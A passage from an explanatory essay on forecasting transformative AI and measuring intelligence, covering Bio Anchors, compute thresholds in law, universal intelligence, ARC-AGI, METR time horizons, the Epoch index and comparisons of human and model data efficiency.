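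Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only part of the weight in her overall forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* summarises that forecast as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. Most forecasters now expect it sooner.

Scott Alexander's blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) traces most of the error in Cotra's forecast to one input. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but later data suggested 3 times. Over ten years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 4,000. When John Crox put the newer figures into a 2023 update of Cotra's model, the predicted date moved to 2030. Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on the efficiency part of the model.

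The estimate of the brain's processing power affected the forecast much less. Crox used a rate of improvement of 10.7-fold a year for computation and algorithms together. At that rate, raising the brain's figure tenfold delays the forecast by about one year, and going from the bottom to the top of Carlsmith's range, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, delays it by about four.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejects the method altogether. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky 2021) begins with Moravec's forecast for 2010 and argues that later forecasts repeat his mistake. Yudkowsky thinks brains and computers use resources so differently that nobody can predict when AI will arrive from the amount a brain uses. The brain runs on 20 watts, for example, but nobody would have predicted human-level AI for the year a computer first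 used 20 watts. He also thinks Cotra's dates are too late, because researchers will probably find a better approach before brute force becomes affordable.

Defenders replied that Cotra was trying to set rough limits on the date and hadn't claimed that AI would have to come from the methods of 2020. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder, wrote on his blog Cold Takes that some conclusions don't depend on her exact numbers. One was that the first models comparable in size to the human brain would probably appear within about a decade.

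Alexander thinks both sides were partly right. Progress has continued to follow training compute fairly smoothly, as Cotra expected, and no new approach has replaced deep learning. But Yudkowsky was right that her predicted dates were too late.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* is more critical, arguing that reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, were the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Earlier GPT models had each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 used only two or three times as much as GPT-4. The post also objects to averaging several anchors when some are absurd. More than 90 percent of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, mostly tiny worms that have little to do with how humans became intelligent.

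Yudkowsky's comparison with electricity goes too far, since giving a computer more electricity doesn't make its programs better, while training models with more compute has made them better for years. But he was right to doubt that an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s could be used to predict when human-level AI would arrive. The forecasts that now look best rely on measured trends in AI, and the brain estimate hardly affects them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports that forecasts from compute-based models now centre on the 2030s for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. In the latest large expert survey it cites, the median forecast for machines that beat people at every task is 2047.

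### The argument that AI would cost too much

Some forecasters used a high figure for the brain to argue that human-level AI was far away. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s and expected hardware to become at most about 100 times more efficient within 15 years. They gave a 16 percent chance that AI able to do nearly all human work would cost less than $25 an hour to run by 2043. They multiplied this by the chances of nine other conditions, such as cheap robots and no major war, to get a 0.4 percent chance of transformative AGI by 2043.

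The cost depends almost entirely on the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s. If an H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and rents for, say, $3 an hour, a system costs $3 an hour if it needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and $300,000 an hour if it needs 10²⁰.

Developments so far count against this part of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's argument. They allowed for AI needing 10,000 times less computation than the brain, but that is still 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 2,700 times what DeepSeek-V3 uses at 50 tokens a second. Costs have also fallen much faster than better hardware alone would allow. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance in maths, science and games of skill has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023, a rate that cuts it by a factor of 100 in less than two years.

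An AI that does well on maths problems can't necessarily do nearly every job, and 2043 is still seventeen years away. The forecast that AI won't manage this by then could still prove right because of problems with robotics, regulation or war, but the price of computation now looks like one of the weaker reasons to expect it.

### Neurons in elephants and whales

Comparing species is another way to test whether more processing power means more intelligence. In 2014, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted the neurons in an African elephant's brain and found 257 billion, three times as many as in a human brain. Assigning the same FLOP/s to every neuron would therefore give the elephant's brain three times the FLOP/s of a human brain.

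But 251 billion of the elephant's neurons, nearly 98 percent, are in the cerebellum. Most of these are probably small granule cells with few synapses each, so counting synapses instead of neurons would narrow the gap between elephants and people. The elephant's cerebral cortex, the part of the brain most closely associated with reasoning and planning, has only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in a person's.

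Cortical neuron counts seem to be a better guide, but they don't rank species reliably either. A 2014 study estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human number. Perhaps these whales are more intelligent than people think, but nobody has found them doing anything like mathematics or engineering.

The link between brain size and intelligence is stronger among closely related animals. A human brain has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, with a broadly similar layout. The link is weak within our own species. A 2015 review by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, so volume accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in scores. Brains, like AI models, seem to benefit from size mainly when the design stays the same.

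### Training compute in law

Governments have used training compute to decide which AI models need extra oversight. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The rules for these models have applied since August 2025. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A 2023 executive order by President Biden also used 10²⁶, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

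Such a threshold has practical appeal because a company can calculate its training compute before it starts, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. The most capable models have mostly come from the largest training runs, so the threshold should cover most of them.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, and that compute thresholds in their current form are likely to fail. Smaller models often outperform larger ones from a year or two before, and developers can improve a model in ways that add little to its training compute, such as letting it reason for longer.

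GPT-5 is an example of her point. On the estimates above, it falls below California's threshold, while the older and less capable GPT-4.5 is above it. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an ability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP takes only 10²⁵ about two years later. At Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, the same drop takes one year.

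The EU's AI Act allows for some of this, because the European Commission can change the threshold and designate models below it. Neither the Act nor SB 53 specifies the precision of the operations, so a 4-bit multiplication counts as much as a 64-bit one.

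## Measuring intelligence by performance

A law that counts training FLOP uses them as a proxy for what a model can do. Testers can also give people and machines the same tasks and compare the results without converting neural spikes into operations. They still have to choose the tasks and decide how much weight to give each one.

### A score over every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid choosing tasks by including every one that a computer could set. They define intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. A chess program, for example, could show the board after each move and give a reward for a win. The formula is

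Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which can be a person, an animal or a program, and Υ(π) is its score.
- μ is an environment, and Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a program can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

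Suppose only two environments existed, one with a 3-bit program and one with a 5-bit program. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earned 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.2 in the complex one would score 0.119, while an agent that earned 0.5 and 1.0 would score 0.094. Legg and Hutter conclude that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A simple program that remembers which actions earned rewards would score higher.

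The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58 as the next term. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the focus on making decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the measure. The environments an agent meets may not be the ones with short programs.

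Nobody can calculate the score, even for a very simple agent. Proving that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify them all. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) therefore tested agents on a random sample of environments.

The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter expected this to matter little for highly intelligent agents, provided the language was simple. But Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that any program can score close to the maximum if the language is contrived enough.

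Legg and Hutter deliberately left efficiency out of their definition of intelligence. They argue that we wouldn't call a rat more intelligent than a person just because it could learn and solve problems equally well with a smaller brain. On this view, the brain's FLOP/s are irrelevant to how intelligent it is, though they may matter a great deal to someone trying to build an equivalent.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

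François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, thought that performance alone was the wrong thing to measure, because developers can buy it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

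Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system has prepared for. Priors are what it knew at the start, and experience is what it has learned from since. If two people reach the same standard at chess, one after 50 games and the other after 5,000, the first has shown more intelligence, other things being equal. Chollet's full formula also relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly either. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it.

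Chollet also created a practical test, now called ARC-AGI. In the original version, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 percent of the private puzzles in the harder second version, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026).

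The third version consists of simple video games without instructions, so players must discover the controls, the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a person. When *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the games in March, people could solve all of them, while the leading AI models scored below 1 percent.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model has since scored 99.9 percent. At its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. The baseline is the median number of actions among players who finished the level, so it leaves out people who gave up.

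That score came from a setup that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves. With the standard setup, which preserved only the notes the model wrote, the same model's best score was 62.7 percent. The test therefore partly measures the memory system around the model.

The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the test set. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed, so Astra cost roughly 20 times as much per game as a person who completed it. The electricity for the person's brain would have cost less than a tenth of a cent. In July 2026, a system called Tycho solved the whole public demonstration set, which anyone can practise on, for only $2,986, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

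Astra therefore learns these games in fewer moves than people do. This doesn't show how it compares with them on Chollet's definition, because the test counts only moves in the game and the definition also takes into account the knowledge a player brings to it. ARC Prize doesn't call Astra a general intelligence, partly because the games have fixed rules and clear goals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the related worry that ARC measures skill at one class of puzzle.

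### Tasks that take people a week

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's "50 percent time horizon" is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. It doesn't measure how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

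METR first times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. It then runs the model on the same tasks several times each and fits a curve to the results:

ln(chance of success ÷ chance of failure) = α − β log₂(human time)

Here α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. A model with a 64-minute horizon and a β of 0.6 should succeed on 77 percent of 16-minute tasks and 23 percent of 256-minute tasks. These percentages are averages over very different tasks. For example, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

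METR's human experts have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without knowing the project. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new employee or freelancer could finish in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need less time.

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

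The trend is more reliable than the figure for any one model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR used experts' estimates for the 29 percent of the 228 tasks in its earlier set that had no valid human timings. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses that set and finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10 percent under different assumptions. But if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

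Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor doesn't represent equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The larger dispute is about work that a program can't mark. METR asked models to design evaluations that its researchers could use, but its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with data on work inside AI companies. By Faisal's figures, the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Estimates based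 on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam derived those estimates from the models' scores on another index, so the conversion could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

### One scale for many tests, and a test of paid work

That other index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. It uses a method from school examinations, in which a model's expected result depends on the difference between its ability and the test's difficulty:

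expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

The value s is how sharply a test separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the published results together. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models link those tests. For example, if models A and B took one test, and B and C took another, B's results link A to C.

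*Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Epoch AI fixed its capability scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it the following week. The zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 174 doesn't mean a model is 16 percent more capable than one scoring 150. The scale has no human reference point, so it can show that models are improving but not how close they are to people.

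In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two models at the top of Epoch AI's own index.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete, in fields such as architecture, video animation and game development. Each agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer. Human evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

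The best agent managed this on 2.5 percent of the projects in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2. The index leaves out jobs that require talking to the client or working in a team, so this result doesn't mean that AI can do 41 percent of remote work.

One model can look superhuman or mediocre depending on the test, as GPT-6 Astra's results show.

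| Measure | Human reference point | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | median number of actions by people who finished the level | 99.9% |
| METR time horizon | time a skilled person new to the project needs | about a working week |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | none | 169 |
| Remote Labor Index | work a client accepted from a freelancer | about 21% |

### Ten bits per second

Performance can also mean the rate at which a person's behaviour conveys information. Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that this rate is about 10 bits per second.

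Their simplest example is a fast typist, who types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Claude Shannon estimated that English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit of information, so the typist produces about ten bits per second. Typists slow down sharply when the text is random letters, which suggests that finger speed isn't the only limit.

Other skills give similar results. A Rubik's cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes log₂(4.3 × 10¹⁹), or about 65 bits. An expert at solving the cube blindfolded memorised an arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 12 bits per second.

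Zheng and Meister contrast this with the eye. They estimate that each of its six million cone cells, which detect colour and detail, can carry about 270 bits per second, for a total of 1.6 × 10⁹ bits per second. They ask why a brain that receives so much information uses so little of it to choose actions.

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025) that the estimate leaves out most of the control of movement. Someone walking over rough ground constantly adjusts many muscles without thinking about it, but the examples count only deliberate choices, such as which key to press.

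The result also depends on which differences in behaviour count. Pressing a key slightly late doesn't change a typist's text, but it does change a pianist's music. If a pianist could choose freely between ten moments for each note, the timing would add log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, per note, which is 33 bits per second at ten notes a second.

Even a correct figure for behaviour would be a poor guide to the computation behind it. A chess player who thinks for three minutes and then chooses one of 30 legal moves produces at most 4.9 bits, or 0.03 bits per second. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes, and its chosen move would also carry at most 4.9 bits. By Christiano's rough figure of ten bits per spike, the brain's neurons send each other about 10¹² bits per second, 100 billion times the typist's output.

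The bit rate isn't a measure of intelligence either. At 50 tokens a second, DeepSeek-V3 writes roughly 125 characters a second, more than ten times the typist's rate, whether or not the text is true. The figure of 10 bits per second can't replace an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, because the two measure different things.

### Words heard by a child and tokens read by a model

Under Chollet's definition, a learner's intelligence depends partly on how much experience it needs. According to recordings by Jill Gilkerson and colleagues (2017), children hear about 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age twelve. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on about 7 trillion words, 90,000 to 300,000 times as many.

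Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2024 that counting words misses most of what a child learns from. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. He assumed that the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry ten bytes a second, which gives about 10¹⁵ bytes over that time. A language model's training data of 10¹³ tokens, at two bytes each, comes to 2 × 10¹³ bytes, about a fiftieth as much. In later talks he assumed one byte a second per fibre, which makes the child's total about five times the model's.

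But a child may learn much less from a byte of vision than a model learns from a byte of text, since most of what the eye sees barely changes from one moment to the next. Children born blind also learn to speak and reason well. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman found in the 1980s that they even learn to use words such as "look" and "see" sensibly. Touch and hearing provide information too, but far less than 10¹⁵ bytes by this method of counting. Vision therefore can't be the main reason that children need so few words.

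Evolution may be a better explanation, because hundreds of millions of years of selection have shaped the brain a child starts with. But the human genome limits how much evolution can pass on. It has about 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, or 750 megabytes, while DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up about 670,000 megabytes at 8 bits each. Genes can therefore supply a general layout and good rules for learning, but they can't specify the strength of each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses.

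Researchers have tested how much a model can learn from about as much data as a child gets. Alex Warstadt and colleagues ran the BabyLM Challenge, in which teams trained models on at most 100 million words. The best entries in 2023 did better on the contest's language tests than some models trained on trillions of words. Those tests mostly covered grammar and basic understanding, so the results don't show that 100 million words are enough to learn medicine or programming. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera worn on one child's head, along with the words spoken nearby. Given a common word, the network picked the right picture out of four 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

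The comparison of data efficiency also depends on when the counting starts. People need far less language than models do, counting from birth or the start of training. But GPT-6 Astra now needs less experience with an unfamiliar game than most people do, counting from the first move. Both results are valid, and a single number for data efficiency would leave one out.

### What test scores leave unanswered

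A test can quickly stop being useful. ARC-AGI-3 went from almost impossible for AI to almost solved in less than a year. METR warned in May 2026 that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and its January suite contained only 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that, with so few long tasks, one model's estimated horizon of about 12 hours had an error range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, but most of their human times are estimates, because timing several experts for weeks is slow and expensive.

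Test scores also don't show how much hardware a future system will need, which is what Moravec and Carlsmith wanted to estimate. In March 2026, nobody could have worked out from scores below 1 percent how much computation a model would need to reach 99.9 percent. Even for a single model, a higher score doesn't always cost more. With the standard setup, Astra scored 17.5 percent for $38,166 at the lowest setting that allowed any reasoning and 62.7 percent for $26,098 at the highest.

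Forecasters can extend a trend in scores without knowing anything about hardware. If the time horizon is 40 hours now and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months. But that trend developed while companies were rapidly increasing the computation they used for training. If companies run short of chips, money or electricity, forecasters will need to know how much of the progress depended on computation, which they can't learn from the scores alone.
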